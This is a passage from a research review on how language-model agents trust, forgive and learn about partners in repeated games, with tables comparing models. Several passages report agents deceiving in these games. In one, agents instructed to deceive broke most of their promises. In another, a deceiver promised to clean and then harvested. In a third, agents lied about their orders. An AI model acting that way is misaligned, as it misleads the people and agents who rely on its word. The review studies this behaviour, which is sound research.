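| 1 and 2 | 0.42 | 2.23 | 0.527 | 2.13 | 0.573 |
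| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.51 | 2.59 | 0.594 | 2.15 | 0.448 |

After one early failure by D, Opus made about 0.8 more checks per game than with a reliable D, and roughly half of the extra checks were on teammates who had done nothing wrong. That fits Chen's description. Sonnet's total number of checks hardly changed after one, two or three early failures. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet checked D more and reduced its checks on the others from about 1.7 per game to 0.9. These averages cover all the games in which D was right, so Sonnet may still have rechecked everyone immediately after a failure, but it did not keep doing so.

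### Does trust recover more slowly than it forms?

Chen reports that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Sonnet is an exception in these figures, averaging 2.19 checks per game after D failed once early on and 2.20 when D never failed.

Most of the failure schedules also don't test recovery well. When D fails in game 1, the agents have no earlier games to base trust on, so in the later games Chen measures how trust forms after a bad start rather than how it recovers. A counting learner would also take longer to trust this D than one that never failed. Before game 11, it would expect a failure with probability 1/6, compared with 1/12 for a D with a perfect record.

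Only the failures in games 4 and 5 come after D has established a record of success. Chen found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that single out the culprit, stayed suspicious for longer after such failures. A counting learner would do the opposite, because the earlier successes still count in D's favor. Right after two failures, it would expect another with probability 3/4 if they were D's first two games, but only 3/7 if three successes came before them. A Bayesian learner could be more suspicious after a late failure if it took the failure as a sign that D had changed, which would make the earlier successes less relevant.

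People don't clearly show either pattern. *How Can I Trust You?* reports that their trust in an automated driving system fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Clustered and spread-out failures

Chen claims that clustered failures sustain suspicion longer than spread-out ones, based mainly on the share of checks the Claude models aimed at D. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%.

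The agents redirected their checks, but they made almost the same number in both cases (2.13 and 2.11 per game for Sonnet, 2.23 and 2.27 for Opus). Chen's tests found no statistically reliable tendency to target D in either Claude model, and Chen treats the total number of checks as the better measure of these models' trust. By that measure, the two early failures had no more effect than the two spread-out ones.

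Results were mixed for the other clustered schedule, in which D failed in games 4 and 5. Sonnet aimed 39% of its checks at D, more than with spread-out failures, but Opus aimed only 27%, compared with 37% for spread-out failures. This is partly because the averages include the three games before D's first failure. If Opus treated D in those games as it treated a reliable D, and made about the same number of checks in every game, its share in the six games after the failures was about 35%. That is close to its share for spread-out failures, but it still wouldn't support the claim. The same adjustment raises Sonnet's share to about 46%.

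A Bayesian learner that allows for change, like the one in *Human Inferences about Sequences*, is sensitive to the order of evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), however, treats order effects in people as a departure from Bayesian updating, and Chen similarly argues that sensitivity to clustering is a departure from counting evidence. A learner that allows for change would describe D's behavior better than one that only counts, because that behavior changes during a run. In the schedule with two early failures, for example, D is always wrong at first and always right afterward.

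The table lists the schedules from least to most suspicious for the counting learner, and Opus's share of checks aimed at D rises in the same order. The switching-partner calculation, with a 2% chance of a switch, also gives this order. Opus's results are therefore consistent with both kinds of Bayesian learner, though they can't show that Opus reasons like one. Sonnet's results fit less well, because its share was lower after three early failures than after two, and spread-out failures had no visible effect on it.

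The differences between schedules are much larger for the agents than for the counting learner, which may reflect how the agents choose more than what they believe. An agent with one coin has reason to spend it on the teammate most likely to be wrong. An agent that does this always checks D if it finds D slightly more suspicious than the others, and never does if it finds D slightly less so. A small difference in belief can then produce a very large difference in the share of checks.

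The agents may also have seen different evidence in the two schedules. Both contain two failures, but an agent can miss a failure if nobody checks D's puzzle and nobody submits a wrong password. In game 2 the agents have little reason to trust anyone yet, so they probably check often. By game 5, D has been right three times in a row and the agents may check less, which would make the second failure easier to miss or to blame on someone else. A perfect Bayesian learner that noticed two failures in one schedule and only one in the other would trust D less in the first.

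### When a summary becomes a verdict

Agents might also react strongly to clustered failures because of how they take notes. After game 1, an agent might write that D's answer could have been wrong. If D fails again in game 2, the agent might change this to "D is unreliable, always check the fourth puzzle", and may keep following that instruction however many times D is right. If D instead fails in games 1 and 5, the agent has three successful games in between to soften or delete its first note, so the second failure may look like another isolated mistake.

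The order in which a model receives evidence can change what it writes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write notes from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. When the model wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% after ten passes through the set. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustration, not an experimental result, of a related problem in which repeated summarizing gradually turns a mild preference into a strong one.

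These examples concern puzzles and preferences, so they show only that the same thing could happen to notes about a partner. To find out whether it does, an experimenter should first record a set of games, so that every agent gets the same evidence. New agents would then play one more game with D, after receiving the record in one of four forms:

- a summary that a model rewrote after every game
- a summary that a model wrote once, from the whole record
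- the full log of what the agents saw, including endorsements and failed passwords
- the rewritten summary together with the full log

If clustering matters only for agents with the rewritten summary, the note-taking causes the effect. If it matters just as much for agents with the full log, the model itself responds to order, and the experimenter can ask whether the model's assumptions about D justify that response. The log's layout is unlikely to confound the result, since Ye and colleagues found that tables and narratives of the same history had similar effects.

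The fourth condition would show whether agents correct a misleading summary when they can check the evidence behind it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for ordinary tasks, such as shopping and household chores in a simulated world. Some agents received only short lessons from earlier attempts, while others could also open the original records and were encouraged to do so when a lesson seemed doubtful. Access to the records raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2. The share of tasks that agents failed with memory but could normally solve without it also fell from 6.5% to 4.5%.

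Some of this could be done with the raw logs Chen has published, without new experiments. If the summaries are the cause, the agents' notes should contain more general verdicts about D after two early failures than after two spread-out ones. Agents should also check D often while the verdict remains in the summary, and the checks should drop when the agent removes it. A learner that gradually revised its estimate would instead check D a little less after each success.

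### What suspicion costs

Chen concludes that agents verify less, decide faster and earn more if they learn to trust. The next table shows how the six models did, with checks, password attempts and survival averaged over the failure schedules.

| Model | Checks per game | Password attempts per game | Survival | Score with reliable D | Average score when D fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 1.69 | 84.4% | 3.80 | 2.90 |
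| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 1.43 | 83.6% | 3.39 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 83.4% | 3.08 | 2.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.91 | 1.48 | 74.5% | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 1.52 | 74.0% | 3.79 | 2.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 0.86 | 43.8% | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example of harmful suspicion. It checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and attempted the password half as often. 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered, and the other 1% were caused by wrong passwords. For the other models too, most deaths happened because nobody volunteered (68% for GPT-5.1).

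However, indecision isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, because an agent might trust all its teammates' answers and still make the mistake of waiting for someone else to volunteer. A volunteer takes the risk of a wrong password and gets no extra reward for a right one, so each player would rather someone else did it. If nobody volunteers, one player dies, so with four alive, each has a 25% chance of dying. An agent that is 90% sure of the password and expects nobody else to volunteer would therefore be safer volunteering than waiting.

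The link between trust and earnings is also weaker without Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear sign of learning to trust a reliable D, but it scored 3.44 with that D, more than either Claude model. An agent that checks little from the start can do well without learning anything about its teammates. According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, most newer models still pay for checks that aren't worth the cost.

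Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but its score fell by over 40% when D was unreliable, while Sonnet's fell by only 14%. Whether the failures were clustered (games 1 and 2) or spread out (games 1 and 5) made little difference for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Claude models, whose scores in the two cases were within 0.06 coins of each other. GPT-5.4 mini earned more when the failures were clustered (2.38 against 2.11), while Gemini 2.5 Flash earned less (0.69 against 1.03).

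## Do agents forgive a partner who betrayed them?

A partner betrays an agent by defecting when it could have cooperated, which is different from making an error such as getting a sum wrong. An agent that forgives goes back to cooperating, and it may do so for three reasons. It may have revised its belief about the partner, for example by concluding that the defection was a slip. It may follow a rule such as tit-for-tat, which returns to cooperation once the partner cooperates, whatever the agent believes. Or it may be inclined to cooperate with anyone.

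Two defections in a row can distinguish these explanations where a single defection often can't. Suppose that one move in ten comes out as the opposite of what the player intended, and that an agent starts out 90% sure its partner means to cooperate rather than defect. The agent cooperates only while it is at least that sure. One defection lowers its confidence to 50%, and one cooperative move restores it. Two defections in a row lower it to 10%, and the partner then needs two cooperative moves to restore it. A tit-for-tat player cooperates again after one cooperative move in both cases, and an agent inclined to cooperate with anyone does so without waiting for a cooperative move. A more elaborate rule that counts defections could produce the same moves as the first agent, so an experimenter would also have to ask the agent for its probabilities.

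### Grim play in early models

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. The game's payoffs may explain this better than a permanent loss of trust. Each player earned 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and its partner nothing. The partner was scripted to defect in the first of ten rounds and cooperate in the other nine, whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting from the second round on, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

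When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, so it didn't need to distrust a partner to defect. Defection is also the equilibrium in a game of known length, because players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. But GPT-4 probably wasn't reasoning this way, since its play didn't change when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

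The researchers also reordered and relabeled the options, changed the cover story, and paid in dollars or coins instead of points. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these versions. In a separate coordination game, it correctly predicted its partner's alternating moves from the fifth round on but kept choosing the option it preferred. Since its choices didn't follow its predictions in that game, its refusal to forgive is weak evidence of what it expected its partner to do.

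*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that other early models stopped forgiving at different points. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with partners that each cooperated with a fixed probability. The prompt showed the last ten rounds.

- Llama 2 played much like a grim player with hostile partners, but switched abruptly to almost unconditional cooperation when the partner defected in less than about 30% of rounds.
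- GPT-3.5 became more cooperative gradually, and did not cooperate fully even with a partner that never defected.
- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any partner that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did.

Llama 3 was harsher than a grim player with the same ten-round memory, which defects only if its partner defected in the last ten rounds. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, that player still cooperates in about 38% of rounds.

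None of these partners responded to what the agent did, so defecting every time would have scored the most points, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 lost points by forgiving. But an agent could discover that its partner was random only by comparing how the partner behaved after the agent cooperated with how it behaved after the agent defected.

When Fontana and colleagues put the full history in the prompt instead of the last ten rounds, Llama 2 also went back to cooperating with a partner that always defected. It began defecting consistently within about ten rounds, then drifted back, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. With the ten-round window, it kept defecting. Because the partner had never cooperated, neither a sensible change of belief nor a rule like tit-for-tat can explain the return to cooperation. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model was generally biased toward cooperation and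 made poor use of long prompts.

### Telling an agent that its partner can make mistakes

The preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 forgave its partner in one version of the game. When the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. The researchers took the idea for this prompt from experiments with people, who are often lenient when moves can go wrong by accident.

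A Bayesian learner should also be more lenient when moves can misfire, because a defection is then weaker evidence of bad intentions. The higher the error rate, the more lenient it should be. If the learner is 90% sure its partner means to cooperate, one defection lowers its confidence to 8% when 1% of moves misfire, but only to 79% when 30% do.

GPT-4's timing doesn't show that it made such an inference. By round 3 it had seen one defection and one cooperative move, after which both the belief-based agent described earlier and a tit-for-tat player would return to cooperation. The partner never defected again, so the two explanations predict the same moves for the rest of the game. GPT-4 may also have treated the sentence about mistakes as a hint to be lenient. An experimenter could test this by varying a stated error rate. A Bayesian agent should forgive more readily when the rate is 30%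 than when it is 1%, but an agent responding to a hint has no reason to.

### Forgiveness when agents can talk

Messages can also help an agent tell an accident from a betrayal. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), pairs of agents running on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move had a 10% chance of being reversed. In some games, each agent could send one sentence per round, which the partner read before its next move. For agents with no special instructions about honesty, the probability of returning to cooperation after both players had defected was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them.

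If these figures are based on the moves agents played rather than the moves they intended, accidental flips alone would produce a rate of 0.10, which would mean the silent agents hardly forgave at all.

For example, in one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. Each agent then retaliated just as the other went back to cooperating. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and in most of the remaining rounds.

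Tirapongprasert and colleagues described the agents' strategies by comparing them with those in the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. They replayed the moves of each game to each program and counted how often the program's next move matched the one the agent had intended. Silent agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, such as one that answers each defection with two, while agents with messages resembled more forgiving versions.

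This method has trouble with games that end in long runs of mutual defection, because tit-for-tat, its harsher versions and grim all predict defection there. Only the few rounds after a cooperative move can distinguish them.

The agents had reason to believe each other's messages. Those without special instructions broke only 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84%. But the uninstructed agents did not keep cooperating on the strength of promises alone. If they had forgiven whenever they read something friendly, the deceivers should have exploited them heavily. The deceivers averaged only 1.69 points per round against them, and the uninstructed agents averaged 1.55, not far above the 1 point that each player gets for mutual defection. When two uninstructed agents played each other, they averaged 2.33 points each.

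The agents were easier to exploit in a four-player game where they could not withhold cooperation from one player without hurting the others. Each player either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stops apples from growing. A deceiver playing with three agents instructed to be benevolent earned 3.76 apples per round when players could not send messages and 7.13 when they could. It often promised to clean and then harvested, while the others kept cleaning.

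### Apologies and compensation

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger experiment on what follows an apology. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologize and could write a message of up to 30 words. After reading each other's messages, both chose their next move, and the trial ended there. The researchers collected 8,640 such records, most of which also described one earlier round and who had apologized after it.

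The table covers cases in which one agent defected against a cooperating partner and then apologized. It shows how often each of the two cooperated next.

| Model | Agent that defected and apologized | Agent it had betrayed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The most forgiving models were not the ones with the most reliable apologies. Gemini agents that apologized nearly always cooperated afterwards, but the agents they had betrayed cooperated less than half the time. Claude agents were less likely to cooperate after apologizing but more likely to forgive. A betrayed agent couldn't have learned these rates, because it saw at most one earlier apology by its partner and what followed, and the researchers had made up that history.

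Distrust may not be the main reason betrayed Gemini and GPT-5.5 agents defected. When both players had defected, these models almost always apologized, and then both players cooperated at least 99% of the time. There too, the agent faced a partner that had just defected and apologized. Because the players move simultaneously, a partner's defection is equally good evidence of its intentions whether the agent itself cooperated or defected. An agent that cared only about those intentions should have cooperated about equally often after being betrayed and after mutual defection, unless it expected the partner that betrayed it to defect again in anticipation of revenge.

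A simpler explanation is that the betrayed agents were trying to equalize the penalties. Players in this game received penalty points, and the betrayed agent had just received 10 while its partner received none. In a further experiment, an agent that apologized could also take on some of its partner's penalty. Gemini agents did this after 8 of 30 betrayals and took on 5 points on average, which leaves both players with 5. Both players cooperated after all eight transfers, whereas betrayed Gemini agents often defected after an apology without a transfer. GPT-5.5 compensated its partner in 29 of 30 cases, and both players cooperated after all 29.

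Compensation didn't have the same result with the other two models. Mistral agents paid after all 30 betrayals, but the betrayed agent cooperated in only one case. Claude agents paid after 14 betrayals, and both players cooperated in 3 of those cases, compared with 9 of the 16 in which Claude only apologized.

These figures don't show the effect of apologies or compensation, because the agents chose when to offer them. For example, betrayed Claude agents cooperated at a rate of 0.76 after an apology and 0.46 without one. But whether Claude apologized depended heavily on the earlier round. It apologized for about 70% of its betrayals if both players had apologized in that round, and for 23% if only Claude had. The betrayed agent's prompt described the same round, which may have directly affected whether it cooperated. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized for practically every betrayal, so their results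 don't allow a useful comparison. The researchers could measure the effect of apologies by adding or removing them at random.

It is also unclear whether Mistral agents are unforgiving or just write unconvincing apologies, because they only read apologies from other Mistral agents. Pairing different models would help distinguish these explanations. A few defections may have resulted from confusion. In one exchange, a Claude agent proposed that both players cooperate but named the option that meant defection.

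Each of these results comes from a single decision about a betrayal that the researchers supplied. Some of the supplied histories contained two betrayals in a row by the same partner, but the table pools them with the rest. The rates therefore don't show whether a forgiving agent had changed its mind about the partner, was following a rule or would have cooperated with anyone. The experiment also ended with the agent's decision, so it doesn't show what a forgiving agent would do if the partner betrayed it again.

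### A betrayal in the middle of a game

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested forgiveness in a relationship that agents had built up themselves. Two Gemini 3.1 Pro agents played a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. A firm that produces x while its partner produces y earns x(15 − x − y). If both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. But each can earn more by raising its own output, and if both keep doing so, they end up producing 5 each and earning 25 each.

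The agents began by producing 5 each and had cut their output to 3.75 by round 5. In round 6, the researchers raised the partner's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75, and the agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, they cut the partner's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75 at once.

The cut, which Yao and colleagues call an apology, was an action rather than a message. At those outputs the partner earned 21.9, well below the 28.1 it got from steady cooperation. The agent could have taken advantage of the cut by producing 6.25, which would have raised its own earnings from 32.8 to 39.1.

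A general inclination to cooperate doesn't explain this behavior well, because the agent did retaliate. Near the end of a game, an agent also raised its output without provocation, to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in the last round, so its cooperation seems to have depended on there being more rounds to come. Either tit-for-tat or a revised belief about the partner could still explain the behavior. For another game in the study, the researchers' cooperative prompt instructed agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, they may have been following a rule from the prompt. The result comes from one illustrative run, in which the partner misbehaved only once.

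### Trust after an exposed lie

*When Agents Lie* gave agents repeated chances to catch each other lying. In one of its games, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone is better off if all order the cheap dish, but each agent gains by ordering the expensive one. The agents announce their orders beforehand and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after each round.

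In groups of five Claude Opus 4.6 agents, every agent broke its word in the first round, and their average rating of each other was 1.00, the lowest possible. Over the next nine rounds, the agents broke between 6% and 28% of their announcements, and the average rating rose to 2.92. GPT-5.2 agents kept lying at least 90% of the time, and their ratings of each other stayed close to 1. In both cases, trust moved in the direction the evidence supported.

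Claude's ratings may still have recovered too little. After ten rounds with the average record of these agents, a learner that started with a uniform prior and counted honest and dishonest announcements would expect an honest one with probability 0.69. Claude's rating of 2.92 is just below "uncertain" on the prompt's scale. But that scale covers both lying and defecting, and the Claude agents kept defecting by ordering the expensive dish almost every time. A partner that honestly announces it will defect could reasonably get a middling score.

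Trust ratings can recover completely without any return to cooperation. In groups of four GPT-5.2 agents and one Claude agent, or the reverse, both models ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one, and the average trust rating climbed from about 1.3 to about 4.0.

In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, honesty and cooperation recovered together among the Claude agents. Their ratings rose from 1.00 to 4.19, and their average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means they were contributing more. GPT-5.2 agents also became honest, breaking only 5% of their announcements by the last round, but by then they were contributing almost nothing.

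## Do agents learn more from good news or from bad news?

An agent that easily forgives a partner's failures may be learning less from them than from the partner's successes. We can detect this bias by comparing the agent's learning rates for good and bad news. Comparing how far its estimate moves isn't enough, because even for a learner that just counts successes and failures, a failure lowers the estimate of a trusted partner more than a success raises it.

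In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, and concluded that it learned more from good news than from bad. The claim that language models learn asymmetrically from their prompts comes from this study, but the study was about rewards from slot machines and involved no partners.

### Three slot-machine tasks

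In the first task, Claude visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two machines, and each machine paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the time. Claude chose which machine to play next from a prompt that listed the results of earlier visits. The researchers ran the task 50 times and fitted two versions of the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the choices, one with a single learning rate and one with separate rates for gains and losses. The version with two rates fitted better, with average rates of 0.87 for gains and 0.10 for losses. People who did this task in an earlier study had the same bias, but less strongly.

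In the second task, the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid. Claude again seemed to learn more from good news about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad news about the other machine. A model with one learning rate for results that supported the choice and another for results that went against it fitted better than a model with four separate rates. This looks more like confirmation bias than optimism.

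The third task mixed Claude's own visits with visits on which someone else had played. Claude learned more from gains (a fitted learning rate of 0.35) than from losses (0.08) when the choice was its own. For the other player's results, a single rate was enough for both gains and losses.

An agent that applied the rates from the first task to a partner would be very trusting. After the teammate's eight correct budget figures, it would be almost certain that the ninth was right. When the ninth turned out to be wrong, its expectation would fall only to 0.90, and one more correct figure would raise it to 0.99. It would estimate that a partner who fails half the time is 90% reliable. If the other two results also carried over, the agent would be lenient with a partner it had picked, harsh with one it had passed over, and even-handed with one whose work it only observed.

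### Why a biased learner might do well

A biased learner can earn more than an unbiased one if its choices are partly random. Suppose one machine pays 10% of the time and another pays 40%. A learner with a learning rate of 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad news comes to value them, on average, at 0.49 and 0.85 of the prize. The bias widens the gap between their values from 0.30 to 0.36, so random variation in the learner's choices is less likely to lead it to the worse machine. With machines that pay 60% and 90% of the time, the same bias shrinks the gap from 0.30 to 0.06, which makes mistakes more likely. Schubert and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which asymmetric updating gave the best results only under certain reward conditions.

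Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch to play these tasks. Each training episode gave the machines new, random chances of paying, and training adjusted each network's weights to increase its winnings. This is called meta-reinforcement learning because the network learns how to learn about unfamiliar machines. They then froze the weights and ran the networks on the three tasks. The networks did better than both Claude and people, and their fitted learning rates showed the same three patterns. Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks.

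But the result may also point to a problem with the method. Networks trained this way are known to behave approximately like an ideal Bayesian learner. When the machines' chances of paying are fixed, an ideal Bayesian has equal learning rates for gains and losses at any given moment. If fitting a model to a nearly ideal learner gives unequal rates, the inequality may come from the model rather than the learner's beliefs. The same could be true of Claude, in which case its unequal rates would not show that it departed from Bayes' rule.

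### Habit and timing

One possible cause is a habit of repeating choices, which none of the models that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude allowed for. In the casino where both machines pay 25% of the time, an agent might win once on machine F and then keep playing it out of habit, without learning anything more.

The fitted model starts both machines at the average payout, which is half the prize. With a single learning rate, F's value would drift down toward a quarter of the prize while the untried machine stayed at half, so the model would predict that the agent leaves. To explain why the agent stays, the model has to keep F's average value above half the prize:

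0.25α₊ / (0.25α₊ + 0.75α₋) > 0.5.

This holds only if the rate for gains, α₊, is more than three times the rate for losses, α₋. The fit would therefore make the agent look like a strongly optimistic learner even though it had stopped learning.

Habit could also produce the other two patterns. If an agent keeps choosing the same machine whatever happens, a model without a habit term can fit those choices by raising the value of the chosen machine and lowering the value of the other, as in the second task. When someone else plays, the agent has no choice of its own to repeat, so habit would not make those results look asymmetric.

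The average reward Claude missed by choosing the worse machine fell from 0.09 on the first visit to 0.05 on the last, so it was learning and not acting on habit alone. But a mixture of learning and habit could have exaggerated the asymmetry. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might explain the fitted rates, though they say experiments with people have not yet supported the alternatives.

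A Bayesian learner can also look biased because its learning rate falls over time. Suppose a partner fails twice and then succeeds eight times. A counting learner with a uniform prior has learning rates of 1/3 and 1/4 for the two failures, an average of 0.29. Its rates for the successes fall from 1/5 to 1/12, an average of 0.13. A model with one constant rate for each kind of news would tend to make this learner look pessimistic. If the partner succeeded twice and then failed eight times, the same learner would look optimistic. Researchers can guard against this by including a model with a falling rate in the comparison. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) notes that this requires little more than adding a trial counter to the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

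### Results from newer models

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks, two of which involve learning from feedback. In the card-sorting task, players match items by color, shape or number without being told which attribute counts, and the correct attribute changes after eight right answers in a row. The model fitted to players' choices has one rate for how far their attention shifts after "correct" and another for how far it shifts after "incorrect". In the gambling task, players draw from four decks that pay rewards and sometimes impose penalties. The table shows the average estimates.

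| | Card sorting: rate after "correct" | Card sorting: rate after "incorrect" | Gambling: share of old value kept each round | Gambling: weight of a loss relative to an equal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.49 |
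| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.87 |

The card-sorting rates are the closest these newer studies come to separate learning rates for good and bad news, and they show little asymmetry. They are all close to 1, which means that players almost completely dropped any attribute that the latest answer had ruled out. That is sensible when the feedback is never wrong. But reliable partners sometimes fail, so a partner's failure is usually weaker evidence, and we can infer little from these rates about how the models would react to it.

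In the gambling task, most of the models gave losses more weight than gains, the opposite of what Schubert and colleagues found for Claude v1.3. A loss lowered DeepSeek-R1's estimate of a deck 1.87 times as much as an equal gain raised it. But the fitted model can't separate how much an agent learns from a loss from how much it dislikes losing.

Li and colleagues use "learning rate" to mean the share of old value that a player keeps, so a higher value in that column means slower forgetting rather than faster learning. An outcome loses half its influence in about two rounds for people and about 31 rounds for DeepSeek-R1. In this respect, the models were closer than people to a counting learner, which never forgets.

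Other researchers fitted a single learning rate. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play 100 rounds of a two-planet game like the one in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*. The rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 when both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. When the planets were equally good, each model at the least random setting made at least 80% of its visits to one planet in at least 90% of its runs. People in earlier research had divided their visits about evenly between two equally good planets.

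The fit also included an inverse temperature, which measures how consistently an agent picks the option it values more. In nearly every condition, the estimate was 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They interpret this as evidence that the agents were that consistent, but the fitted model does not seem able to reproduce how rarely the agents switched. A learner with a single learning rate values a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time at about 0.25 on average. With an inverse temperature of 5, it should leave that planet on about 22% of visits, even if it values the other planet at zero. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of failures. The fitted learning rates may therefore partly reflect a habit of staying, which the researchers suggest adding to future models.

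In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for a learning model instead of choosing one in advance. They used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to find programs that predicted the moves of people and four language models in rock-paper-scissors. The players had played games of up to 300 rounds against scripted opponents. For each kind of player, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

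The programs treated good and bad news differently:

- Those for people and Gemini 2.5 Flash had separate learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results.
- The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro had one rate for wins and another for ties and losses.
- The one for GPT-5.1 learned faster from larger payoffs of either sign. Because a win earned three points and a loss cost one, it could learn at most 18% faster from wins than from losses.
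- The one for GPT OSS 120B had a single rate.

For people and the two Gemini models, the programs allow the two rates to differ but do not specify which is larger. The exact form of the asymmetry is also uncertain, because the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's moves almost equally well despite handling good and bad news differently. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors also isn't reliable or unreliable. A bad result can still be useful, because a player who loses a round may have learned exactly what the opponent will do next.

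### When agents hardly vary their choices

Some agents behave so consistently that we can infer very little from their choices about how they learn. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a scripted employer decides whether to inspect. They also tested 67 people. They fitted several learning models, none of which had separate learning rates for good and bad news.

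The same model best described GPT-5 and people. In it, the employee tracks the employer's past choices and anticipates how the employer will react to its own. DeepSeek, when simply asked for a choice, worked in only 1.4% of rounds and switched between working and shirking less than once per game on average. A simple reward-learning model predicted its choices better than the alternatives did, but players simulated with the fitted parameters worked in 66% of rounds. GPT-4.1 had the same problem. It worked in 4.8% of rounds, while its simulated players worked in 59%.

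The model could predict DeepSeek's choices well and still simulate them badly because the two tests use different histories. To predict the next choice, the model uses DeepSeek's actual choices so far, which were almost all to shirk. In a simulation, it has to generate the whole history itself, and small errors can accumulate until the simulated player behaves quite differently from DeepSeek. When an agent almost never changes its choice, fitting the model to its data does little to correct those errors, because many combinations of learning rate and inverse temperature predict the same unchanging behavior.

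Running the same agent more often doesn't necessarily help. Sohail and colleagues found almost no variation in fitted parameters across runs of the same model with the same prompt, so they could interpret how parameters related to behavior only for people, who differed from one another. Small variation can also make trivial differences look enormous. In the card-sorting task used by Li and colleagues, the rate after "correct" was 0.9997 for GPT-4o and 0.9974 for people. Because the estimates within each group were nearly identical, the standardized effect size was almost 19. Researchers usually call 0.8 large.

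### How to measure the two rates for a partner

It is unknown whether current agents learn more from a partner's successes or failures, because no published study seems to have measured separate learning rates for the two. The rates of 0.87 and 0.10 come from an old model playing slot machines, and the newer fits come from tasks involving cards, planets and opponents. In Hang and colleagues' trust game, people reacted about equally to good and bad surprises, but the models barely adapted.

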